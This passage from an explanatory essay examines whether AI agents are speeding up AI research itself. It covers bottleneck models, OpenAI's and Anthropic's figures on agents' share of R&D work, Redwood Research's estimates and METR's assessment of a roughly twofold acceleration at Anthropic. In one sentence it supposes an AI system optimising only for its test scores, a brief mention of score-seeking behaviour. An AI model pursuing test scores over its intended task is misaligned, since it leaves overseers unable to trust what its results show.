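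The result depends on removing people from research completely, or nearly so, and on γ not already including better taste. If γ does include it, Jaffe and Sherburn would be counting the same improvement twice. If companies must keep employing people for even a modest part of research because AI systems lack know-how, progress could still depend on growing budgets rather than become self-sustaining.

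Gaps in AI's know-how could also make the acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited improvement in that part could at most double overall efficiency unless the other part also improved. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing the model itself.

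They also separate the narrow abilities that AI research requires from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate alone, which would produce an explosion as Forethought describes it, followed by the slow entry into other work that Reed predicts. But narrow progress could also end the delay, for instance if an AI system trying only to raise its test scores found a far more efficient way to learn.

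### What AI companies report

According to the companies' own figures, AI is doing a rapidly growing share of research while people still supply much of the judgement. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by its research staff. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the staff.

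OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, but that understates its importance, because a short plan can determine months of work. Someone also had to intervene to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. Colleagues say that the agents are excellent at tracing faults in the company's own systems, which outsiders know nothing about. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it suggests that agents can find or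 work out much of the local know-how that newcomers used to get from colleagues.

Anthropic released its own figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AI did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of cases. It did not work fully autonomously in any of them, which would include finding the problem and deciding what to do about it.

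These figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to progress because staff who work five times as fast with AI still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had put the speed-up needed for that doubling at about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it was seeing. The gap between these estimates shows how little anyone knows about what limits research once labour is plentiful.

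METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and tried to measure the pace of progress there. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

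Outsiders can't examine the evidence for that last conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, where any effect of missing know-how would be most likely to appear.

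A twofold acceleration is strong evidence that AI systems don't need complete research know-how to speed research up. But people were still choosing the problems and judging the results, so it is much weaker evidence of how fast research would go without them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If judgement is one of them, any shortage of it will limit the overall speedup more as agents get faster at everything else.
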